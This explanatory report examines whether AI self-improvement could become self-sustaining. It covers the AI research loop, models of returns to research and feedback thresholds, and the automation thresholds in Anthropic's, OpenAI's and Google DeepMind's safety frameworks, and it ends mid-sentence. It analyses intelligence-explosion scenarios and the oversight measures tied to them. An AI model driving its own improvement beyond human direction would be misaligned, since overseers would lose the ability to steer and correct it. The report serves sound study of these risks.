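# Which capabilities would make AI self-improvement self-sustaining

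## How AI research is done, and where AI already does it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to improve the AI that will carry out the next round of improvement. A modest form of it is already routine at Anthropic and OpenAI, which use their own models to write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them. Researchers disagree about whether the process could become self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating through its own feedback while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Part of the disagreement is about which abilities an AI system would need before that could happen.

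People use the term RSI loosely. The Associated Press (2026), in *What is recursive self-improvement?*, found that some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly, including even cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon peter out. His broader usage is more convenient here because it leaves open whether successive rounds of improvement speed up.

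### Models, agents and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turns text into more text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pre-training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

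Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, in a stage called post-training. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score, or training signal, can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

An AI agent is a language model inside a software harness that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal. A chatbot can suggest a correction to a program, but an agent can also open the files, make the correction, run the tests and try again when they fail.

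### Following one change round the loop

Suppose a research team wonders whether more mathematics in the last part of pre-training would make a model reason better. The team could use the same chips to test hundreds of other things, so choosing this question is a bet that the answer will matter.

The team then designs the experiment. A full-size training run is far too expensive for testing a hunch, so the team plans to train several small models, some on the old recipe and some on the new one. It gives every model the same total amount of text and computation, since otherwise a better score might only reflect more training. It also decides beforehand which tests will count.

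Someone then writes the code that builds the new mixture of texts and launches the runs. One crashes overnight because of a faulty machine, which is easy to notice. The others finish, and the models trained on extra mathematics score much better than expected. A careful researcher gets suspicious, looks through the added texts, and finds that some contain the test questions. The team removes those texts, repeats the runs, and is left with a small gain.

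Somebody then has to interpret the result. Two runs of an identical recipe can differ a little by chance, so the gain may be noise. Even if it is real, it may disappear in a model a thousand times larger. The team can drop the idea, run a bigger experiment, or accept the change without further testing. An accepted change goes into a large training run with many others, some of which may interact with it. When that run ends, the company evaluates the new model for ability and safety, and researchers start using it for their next round of questions. This cycle from a question to a working successor is called the AI research loop.

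Published descriptions divide this work in different ways. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, divides it between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate chips among projects. Engineers write the code, watch the runs, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The example of the leaked test questions suggests that the two jobs overlap in practice, since finding them took both an engineer's patience with data and a scientist's doubt about a result that looked too good.

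*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into six stages (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It is named after the standard database of American occupations. Epoch AI staff rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement), and split a task whenever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. The ratings are their own judgement. They also acknowledge that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like how people do research now, which a list of human tasks would miss.

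In all these schemes, the steps depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in the company's own work, a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop. A step that limits the whole process however fast the others become is called a bottleneck, and much of the argument over self-improvement is about where bottlenecks will appear once AI has taken over the easier steps.

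### What the research consumes

The team in the example used four inputs. Its members supplied ideas and judgement. The small models used experiment compute, the chips on which researchers test ideas, and the large run at the end used training compute. Both the small models and the large run needed data, here the mathematical texts. Agents complicate this account a little because they also run on chips, so a company that replaces a programmer with an agent substitutes compute for human work.

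Compute for experiments rarely goes unused. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on Astra, then its newest model, to more secure systems after early signs that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by more than half in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

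A company can get a better model by buying more chips and using its existing methods, or by finding methods that get more out of the same number of chips. Software progress is the second kind of improvement, which comes from better algorithms, data and training methods with no increase in chips. The extra mathematics would be a small part of that progress. Software progress can make a model more capable, or provide the same capability with less computation, which lets a company run more copies of its AI researchers on the machines it owns.

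New methods and more computing power are often hard to separate as sources of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent improvement in models to post-training techniques and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. Reasoning at length was a new method, and it improved results by using more computing power.

AI could feed back into either source. Ord's list of loops includes AI that designs better chips or better tools for making them, AI that makes pre-training cheaper or more effective, and AI that adjusts its own weights or rewrites its own harness. A new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone benefits, while a company can use a better training method in its next run, so the most dramatic forecasts tend to rest on software. Even with software, each cycle takes time, and Ord points out that for many of these loops it could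 take months or years.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The thought that such a loop might run away is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave it its best-known form, which comes to four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being.
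2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step looks reasonable. If people managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it, unless the machine is already at some limit. The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth. An explosion needs many rounds of improvement, and as Ord observes, Good only implies this repetition. Repetition would not be enough either, because each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find, so that progress continued slowly without an explosion. Good gives no reason why the pace should rise, such as each round being easier than the last.

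Good also does not say which ability starts the process, and he had no need to, because he defined his machine as superior at everything. His earlier versions require less of the machine but are hardly more specific. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, requires only a machine that is "good enough" to be put to work on a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it is constructed, and then asking it for a larger and more economical design. The phrase "good enough" matters here because it allows the process to begin well short of ultraintelligence, but Good does not specify what a machine would need to be good enough.

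Good wrote in 1962 that machines might hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful for looking things up and translating languages, though he thought the odds were against this and guessed that the intelligence explosion would arrive in 1978. Half a century later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still presented the subject as an open problem. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to make RSI a central concern of AI safety research, started from Good's paragraph and gave a section to the minimal conditions that would start an explosion.

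### Five candidates

Five abilities have the most support as the one that would make AI self-improvement self-sustaining, and they apply at different points in the research loop. Superhuman coding applies to building and debugging, where an AI that programmed as well as the best engineers, but faster and in many copies, would take over most of the engineer's job. Autonomous experimentation means taking a question someone has posed, designing experiments to answer it, and working through failed runs to a result. Reliability over weeks matters at every step, because a system that loses track of its purpose or builds on an early mistake will not complete the loop. Research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth the effort and to judge what results mean, matters at the start and again when the team decides what to do next. A system's ability to check and train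 itself applies to training and evaluating its successor. The system would supply its own training signal and determine without human help whether the new model was better.

The mathematics experiment shows how these capabilities differ. A good programmer with no taste might have flawlessly run an experiment that wasn't worth running, and a system with taste but no way to check its work might have accepted the inflated scores.

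### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

Two essays by AI companies give the most detailed public account of how much of the loop AI now covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, writes most of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems. People still set the goal of an engineering task, but they no longer have to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It is still far behind them at picking worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and knowing when to abandon an approach.

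Favaro and Clark address the objection that the part left to people may be the part that matters. They answer that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a fair description of much of the work, but it does not show how far that progress would get without someone choosing well which problems to fix. Anthropic defines RSI as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that it has not reached this and that the outcome is not inevitable. On present evidence, it thinks the most likely future is one in which gains compound while people continue to set the direction. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

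OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company sorted its agents' work by Epoch AI's stages and found that it grew at every stage during 2026, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because fewer people came. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced, and they still needed a lot of steering, particularly on longer tasks. People set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

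OpenAI is fairly careful about what this proves. Researchers were running more experiments than before, but they also had more chips, so the increase was not all due to the agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its counts of code and experiments. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a much more anxious companion essay. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki warned that faster progress brings new dangers and called on companies to slow down voluntarily.

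Both firms are describing their own products, and outsiders can check little of the detail. But the heavy use of AI is real. Toner and colleagues heard the same in private from people working at the leading companies, a year before either essay. Its significance is less clear. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, stresses how far agents that answer engineers' requests are from agents that manage the entire endeavour. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see this practice as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others liken it more to the arrival of modern programming languages. The experts at their workshop disagreed about whether AI progress was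 more likely to accelerate or to level off. Toner and colleagues link that disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works, and they warn that new data on automation may not resolve it.

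## What "self-sustaining" means

The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show that AI helps with AI research, and it is tempting to read them as evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. They are evidence of something weaker. People often run four claims together in this debate:

- Uplift means that a researcher or team produces more with AI than without it.
- Acceleration means that AI progress as a whole has become faster.
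- Autonomy means that AI can do all the research, so that a company no longer needs human researchers.
- Self-sustaining progress keeps accelerating with chips and people fixed, because each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Good's intelligence explosion needs self-sustaining progress, which does not follow from uplift, acceleration or autonomy.

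### Progress that does not sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether AI now helps AI research enough to make progress self-sustaining. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated, from reported figures on how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. By these estimates, every new model makes researchers more productive, but the gain is too small to produce another gain of the same size.

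They acknowledge that this calculation is rough, and they do not rule out a crossing in the near future because the return has been rising. An engineer's uplift can also be a poor guide to the pace of research. If programming takes half of a project's time, a tool that made programming instantaneous would only double the project's speed.

Acceleration can be large without being self-sustaining. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The world would get a decade of ordinary progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous. But the curve of progress would keep the same shape, compressed into a tenth of the time, so any eventual slowdown would come sooner. A company can also accelerate by buying chips and hiring people, without any feedback from AI.

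Autonomy looks like a better candidate, and Anthropic has moved quickly towards it. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Even a share of 100 percent would not settle whether AI self-improvement is self-sustaining.

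AI research can run without humans and still slow down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months.

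Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling is faster than the one before. In both versions, ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers doubles each time. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

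Self-sustaining progress does not strictly require autonomy either, because the definition holds the number of human researchers constant but doesn't require it to be zero. Those researchers may well slow progress, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models the growth of research capacity as depending on the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do.

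### The condition on r

Economists summarise how quickly research gets harder with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. A "doubling" of AI software is an improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or that helps research equally in another way, such as by making each researcher more capable.

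Let A be the level of software and E the cumulative research effort, in units that make both equal to one at the start. The condition for self-sustaining progress then takes four steps:

1. By the definition of r, A = E^r.
2. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to the level of software, so dE/dt = kA for some constant k.
3. Differentiating the equation in step 1 and substituting from step 2 gives dA/dt = rk × E^(r − 1) × A.
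4. Since E = A^(1/r), it follows that (dA/dt)/A = rk × A^(1 − 1/r).

The left-hand side of the last equation is the percentage growth rate of software. If r is above one, the exponent on the right is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is one, the exponent is zero and the growth rate is constant, so software improves exponentially. If r is below one, the growth rate falls, but software keeps improving.

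Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next few look like this:

| r | Research effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

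With r at 1.5, an endless series of doublings would take about 29 months in total. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would be infinitely good by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. People who use such equations expect something to break the pattern first, and how far software would improve before that is an open question.

With r at 0.7, software would double five times in about five years, compared with ten times if r were one. Progress can still be fast with r below one, depending largely on how long the first doubling takes. In one case that Eth and Davidson work through, the first doubling takes one month, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year even with r at 0.7. That may be roughly as much as the best AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including the gains from more and better chips. They call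 this outcome a "fizzle", which may be misleading because the change is still very rapid.

The derivation makes some strong simplifying assumptions. It holds the number of chips fixed, which is conservative because companies would probably keep buying them, but it is optimistic in ignoring the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute would hold the AI researchers back. It also assumes that AI does all the research from the start, and that a thousand researchers working in parallel get through a thousand times as much as one, with no duplicated effort.

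Relaxing the last assumption makes a large difference to the speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, multiplies the exponent by a number p, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Here p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when parallel labour doubles. Their median value for p is 0.3, which allows for duplicated work and the limited supply of experiment compute. With this value and r at 1.5, a first doubling of six months is followed by doublings of about 5.6, 5.2 and 4.9 months. The threshold for r is still one, but the early stages of this explosion would be hard to notice.

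### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, because human research has returns too. If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, though both are hard to measure.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much stronger each innovation makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted the gains in playing strength into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and used the number of tests to measure research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of one, but the data do not rule out a value above it.

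Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method of optimisation) and programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For each field, it had only one average growth rate for software and used the number of people publishing relevant papers as a proxy for effort. All four median estimates were above one, though none reliably. The median for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole American economy was about 0.25, so the returns to software research seem unusually high.

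These figures measure different things. The computer vision estimate concerns the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much data it needs, while the derivation above depends on how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because the data are better, and it does not see strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. Favoring the better data is statistically reasonable, but chess engines are very different from language models, so even precise data about them may not help much here.

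Eth and Davidson start from the figure for computer vision, which they consider more relevant than the one for chess. They raise it to a best guess of about 1 to 4 because it leaves out new capabilities and post-training methods. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2 because past software progress happened while researchers were getting more and more computing power.

Davidson and Houlden start with a value of 1.4 and adjust it in steps. They double it because a more efficient training method can yield a more capable model as well as a cheaper one, then raise it to about 4 for post-training improvements. They lower it to 3 because the supply of experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 to account for returns getting worse by 2030, which leaves a median of about 1.2.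 They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimate a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after full automation.

The median stays close to the starting value because the upward adjustments multiply it by almost three and the downward ones divide it by more than three. Several of these factors are informed guesses, and a fairly small change in any one of them could push the result below one. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and warn readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

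The most recent central estimates of r, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, including language models. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They regard the evidence as preliminary but think it supports the possibility of an explosion.

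Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about their own estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. They object that counting papers about language models misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique in the Transformer that came largely from computer vision. Counting the staff and chips of AI companies also misses academic work. Correcting these omissions might raise r. But if experiment compute matters as much as its share of research spending suggests, their estimates fall by a factor of three, which puts all of them below one.

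They also doubt that the equations apply. Economists developed them for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by orders of magnitude. With enough researchers, the equations allow unlimited progress in five minutes, which cannot be right because experiments take time to finish.

Ho and Whitfill would rather test the assumptions directly. An experimenter could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, or check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This seems more useful than adjusting the computer vision estimate again, but it would not settle everything. Few organisations can afford to test ideas at the largest scale, and Ho and Whitfill concede that good data can still go into a bad model. For now, the central estimates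 for AI are fairly close to one, with wide uncertainty on both sides, so nobody can say with much confidence whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down after full automation.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

The derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a condition that can also apply while people still take part in the research. The condition is that R = χa/σ is above one. A small improvement in AI then leads, through better research, to a further improvement larger than itself. R resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each infected person infects.

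Capability in this model is the ability to do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard at lower cost. The three terms on the right are:

- a, the recursive gain: how much a small increase in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi), the operational closure: the fraction of that potential gain that survives evaluation, integration and training and reaches a successor system.
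- σ (sigma), the hardness of the frontier: how much the same increase in capability reduces the productivity of further research, because the easier improvements have gone.

Suppose an improvement could make research 10 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost because nobody has time to check the AI's proposals, leaving 5 percent. If further progress has become 4 percent harder, R is 1.25 and the improvement more than reproduces itself. If it has become 8 percent harder, R is about 0.6 and the effect fades over successive rounds.

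The simple model from the previous pages is the special case in which AI does all the research and no benefit gets lost. A 1 percent improvement in software then adds 1 percent to research effort, so χa equals 1. The same improvement makes further progress 1/r percent harder, so σ equals 1/r, and R equals r.

The boundary does not correspond to a level of capability. Two companies could use the same model and be on opposite sides of it if only one had an efficient way of checking and adopting the model's ideas. More autonomy would not necessarily help, because even a fully automated system has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation. A process with many people in it can have high closure if they handle the AI's contributions well.

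Progress can also be fast when the loop is subcritical, meaning that R is below one. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or human effort speeds up everything, including how quickly research gets harder, so R stays the same. More compute can still raise R indirectly, for example by letting a company test more of the AI's ideas. Subcritical feedback can still matter. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never exceeds one, but AI reaches a level he labels superintelligence about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback.

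Conversely, a loop that has just become supercritical may look ordinary. The rate of amplification near the boundary is roughly proportional to R − 1, so it is barely visible when R is 1.02. In a "weak" scenario, R rises modestly above one and falls back before AI reaches general human-level competence. There is never an obvious takeoff, but AI reaches that level in about year 13 instead of year 24. Benchmark scores could not reliably distinguish this from faster progress with some other cause. Telling them apart would require evidence of whether each increase in research ability was getting better at producing the next.

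Delay limits how fast improvements can compound, because an improvement contributes nothing to the next round until someone has built it into a working system. Burtsev calls this delay τ (tau). However much research a company does each month, the rate of amplification cannot exceed ln(R)/τ. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement would take at least ten months to double. Halving the delay would halve that minimum, but adding chips would help only if it shortened the delay or raised R.

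Amplification can also end. Burtsev assumes that any given approach to AI has a ceiling, and that research becomes ever harder as capability approaches it. Eventually σ outgrows the realised gain and R falls below one. A new architecture could raise the ceiling and start another episode. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating training as a combination of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Progress speeds up while AI makes that process cheaper, then stalls once the other accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. They also note that some improvements run out quickly. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

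Several labs can be supercritical together even if none of them is alone. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each lab alone would be subcritical, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. In Burtsev's scenario of an open research community, three subcritical groups share their advances freely and go from general human-level AI to superintelligence in under three years. In his scenario of secretive labs, this takes about six years, even though the leading lab starts with a reproduction number of one from its own work. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss a self-sustaining process in the industry as a whole.

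Burtsev has not shown which of these situations resembles the present one. No one has directly measured gain, closure or hardness, so he chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. He took the overall timescale from surveys of experts. The scenario dates are therefore of little use as forecasts. The condition itself is more reliable, and Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a very similar one.

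### Forms of growth

Growth can "keep accelerating" in more than one way, and Ord separates two that economic models tend to merge. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. It is singular if it also approaches a vertical asymptote, a date by which modelled capability exceeds every finite level. In the derivation of r, any value above one gives singular growth, but Ord shows that this is largely an artefact of treating feedback as continuous.

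In reality, a company has to complete the loop one round at a time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least, say, a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so singular growth is impossible however large the improvements become. Singular growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Some rounds are already short, such as those in which an agent rewrites its own software harness, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

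Super-exponential growth is much easier to get than a singularity, since improvements can become larger each round while the rounds stay the same length. Ord's example is a system whose monthly growth goes from 10 percent to 20 and then 30. If that pattern continued, there would be no asymptote, though someone used to the economic models might conclude that a singularity was approaching. So evidence that progress has become self-sustaining would not show that it was about to become unlimited.

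Ord also describes a milder scenario that he finds plausible. At first, human research produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Eventually the rounds cannot get any shorter, and if each still improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a much faster exponential before levelling off at some ceiling. Progress would be self-sustaining in the sense used here only while the growth rate is rising, though the faster exponential phase that follows might well be more dangerous.

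Whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, and on that underlying scale the same programs improve exponentially. Claims about self-sustaining progress therefore have to specify what is accelerating. The derivation of r measures software in numbers of equivalent AI researchers, which makes it closer to a theory of ever more AI labour than of ever greater intelligence.

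The transition is also hard to detect by measurement, because whether growth is singular depends on how capability relates to its rate of increase over the whole future, and measurements cover only the past. Ord treats returns above one over some period as evidence for an explosion and returns below one as evidence against it, but neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about the future. He suggests also tracking how the returns are changing and how much further generation times can fall.

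## Thresholds defined by ability, by replacement and by speed

Nobody can yet observe the feedback condition directly, so forecasters and AI companies use thresholds that should be easier to recognise. Some describe what an AI can do, some whom it could replace, and some how fast AI progress has become. A lab can meet one of these thresholds without meeting the others. For example, it might double its pace of progress without replacing any staff, or have an AI that could replace all of them but is too expensive to run.

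### What the AI can do

The superhuman coder is the best-known threshold of ability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Speed and cost matter because even an excellent programmer would change little if it took a month to fix each bug. The definition does not cover choosing experiments or interpreting results, so a company could have a superhuman coder and still rely on people for both.

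OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a more demanding threshold of ability. It lists capabilities that require extra safeguards and grades them High or Critical. A model can reach Critical for self-improvement by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that OpenAI does not explain. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, objects that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs a criterion for when an agent is superhuman as a scientist overall. The objection seems fair, because an agent might beat every human at tuning a training run and still be very bad at deciding what to train.

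The High grade is closer to a measure of uplift. A model reaches it if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, its impact equals that of giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI takes this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, but the assistants might do little for the company's overall pace if, for example, researchers were already waiting for chips.

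This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, and may not last. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. But in August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite its rules.

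### Whom the AI could replace

A superhuman AI researcher does all the cognitive work of AI research at least as well as the best human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) roughly define this milestone as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI. They now expect this to happen in 2027.

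The people in this comparison have no AI to help them, so the milestone is a little easier to reach than it may sound. A company could prefer the AI workforce to the human one and still get better results from a mixture of both. Lifland and colleagues also use a broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could carry out AI research without much of that breadth.

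Eth and Davidson's calculations at Forethought start from full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every part of the work without human help. This threshold is defined by the tasks AI can do, regardless of what a company would prefer or how much the AI would cost.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include cost in their thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. One way to meet its threshold for automated AI research is for Anthropic's models to be able to "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

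Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a threshold called "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML R&D is machine-learning research and development). A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

An AI system that could replace the research staff at four times the cost would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's wording also covers the entire research staff at once, whereas Google DeepMind's covers "any team". A system might be able to do the work of each team but not decide which teams should get the chips, and whether it would meet Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how one reads that phrase.

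### How fast progress has become

Anthropic's threshold can also be met through speed, with no replacement at all. This route has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research or engineering is a plausible explanation for much of the doubling, as opposed to more chips, more staff or a general rise in productivity.
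- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to "even greater acceleration".

Anthropic clarified its wording in April 2026 after readers questioned what it meant by doubling the rate of progress. In the current policy's example, the company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of progress, so the gain is about 81-fold (9 × 9).

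This is a much larger change than doubling each researcher's output. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to reach the 81-fold gain. That much software progress ordinarily takes three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour this would take. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace without adding experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times because the necessary speed-up in software progress is uncertain.

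Even that would not be enough for long. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about tenfold after several months of acceleration. This estimate depends heavily on giving labour and experiment compute equal weight, and if compute matters more, the uplift has to be larger. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argues that it already has.

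OpenAI sets a higher bar for speed. A model also counts as Critical if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a generation taking four weeks. The faster pace must be sustainable for several months. A lab moving three times as fast as before could be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's, although the two can't be compared exactly because their baselines differ.

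OpenAI calls speed a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist a leading one. This is sensible, since an ability can appear before a company has had time to use it. But OpenAI presents both as indicators of "fully automated AI R&D", and speed is a poor one because a lab could become five times faster with people still making important decisions.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's "ML R&D acceleration level 1" once the company has used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. The definition gives no numerical threshold. Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from systems of models integrated into workflows rather than from a model alone, which fits Burtsev's point that a company's position depends on more than its model.

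All of these company thresholds exist to trigger safeguards. At its Critical grade, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection of model weights at its acceleration level and even stronger protection at its automation level. Anthropic's plans include keeping comprehensive logs of critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. Companies can reasonably trigger safeguards in response to a large acceleration without first establishing that it sustains itself. OpenAI says it is concerned that new capabilities and risks could arrive faster than its oversight can handle, and this could happen whether or not the acceleration is self-sustaining.

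### Levels of self-improvement

Another approach is to grade how much of the improvement process the AI controls. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, published a ladder of this kind in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They hope that self-improvement could reduce the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The ladder has five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises as follows:

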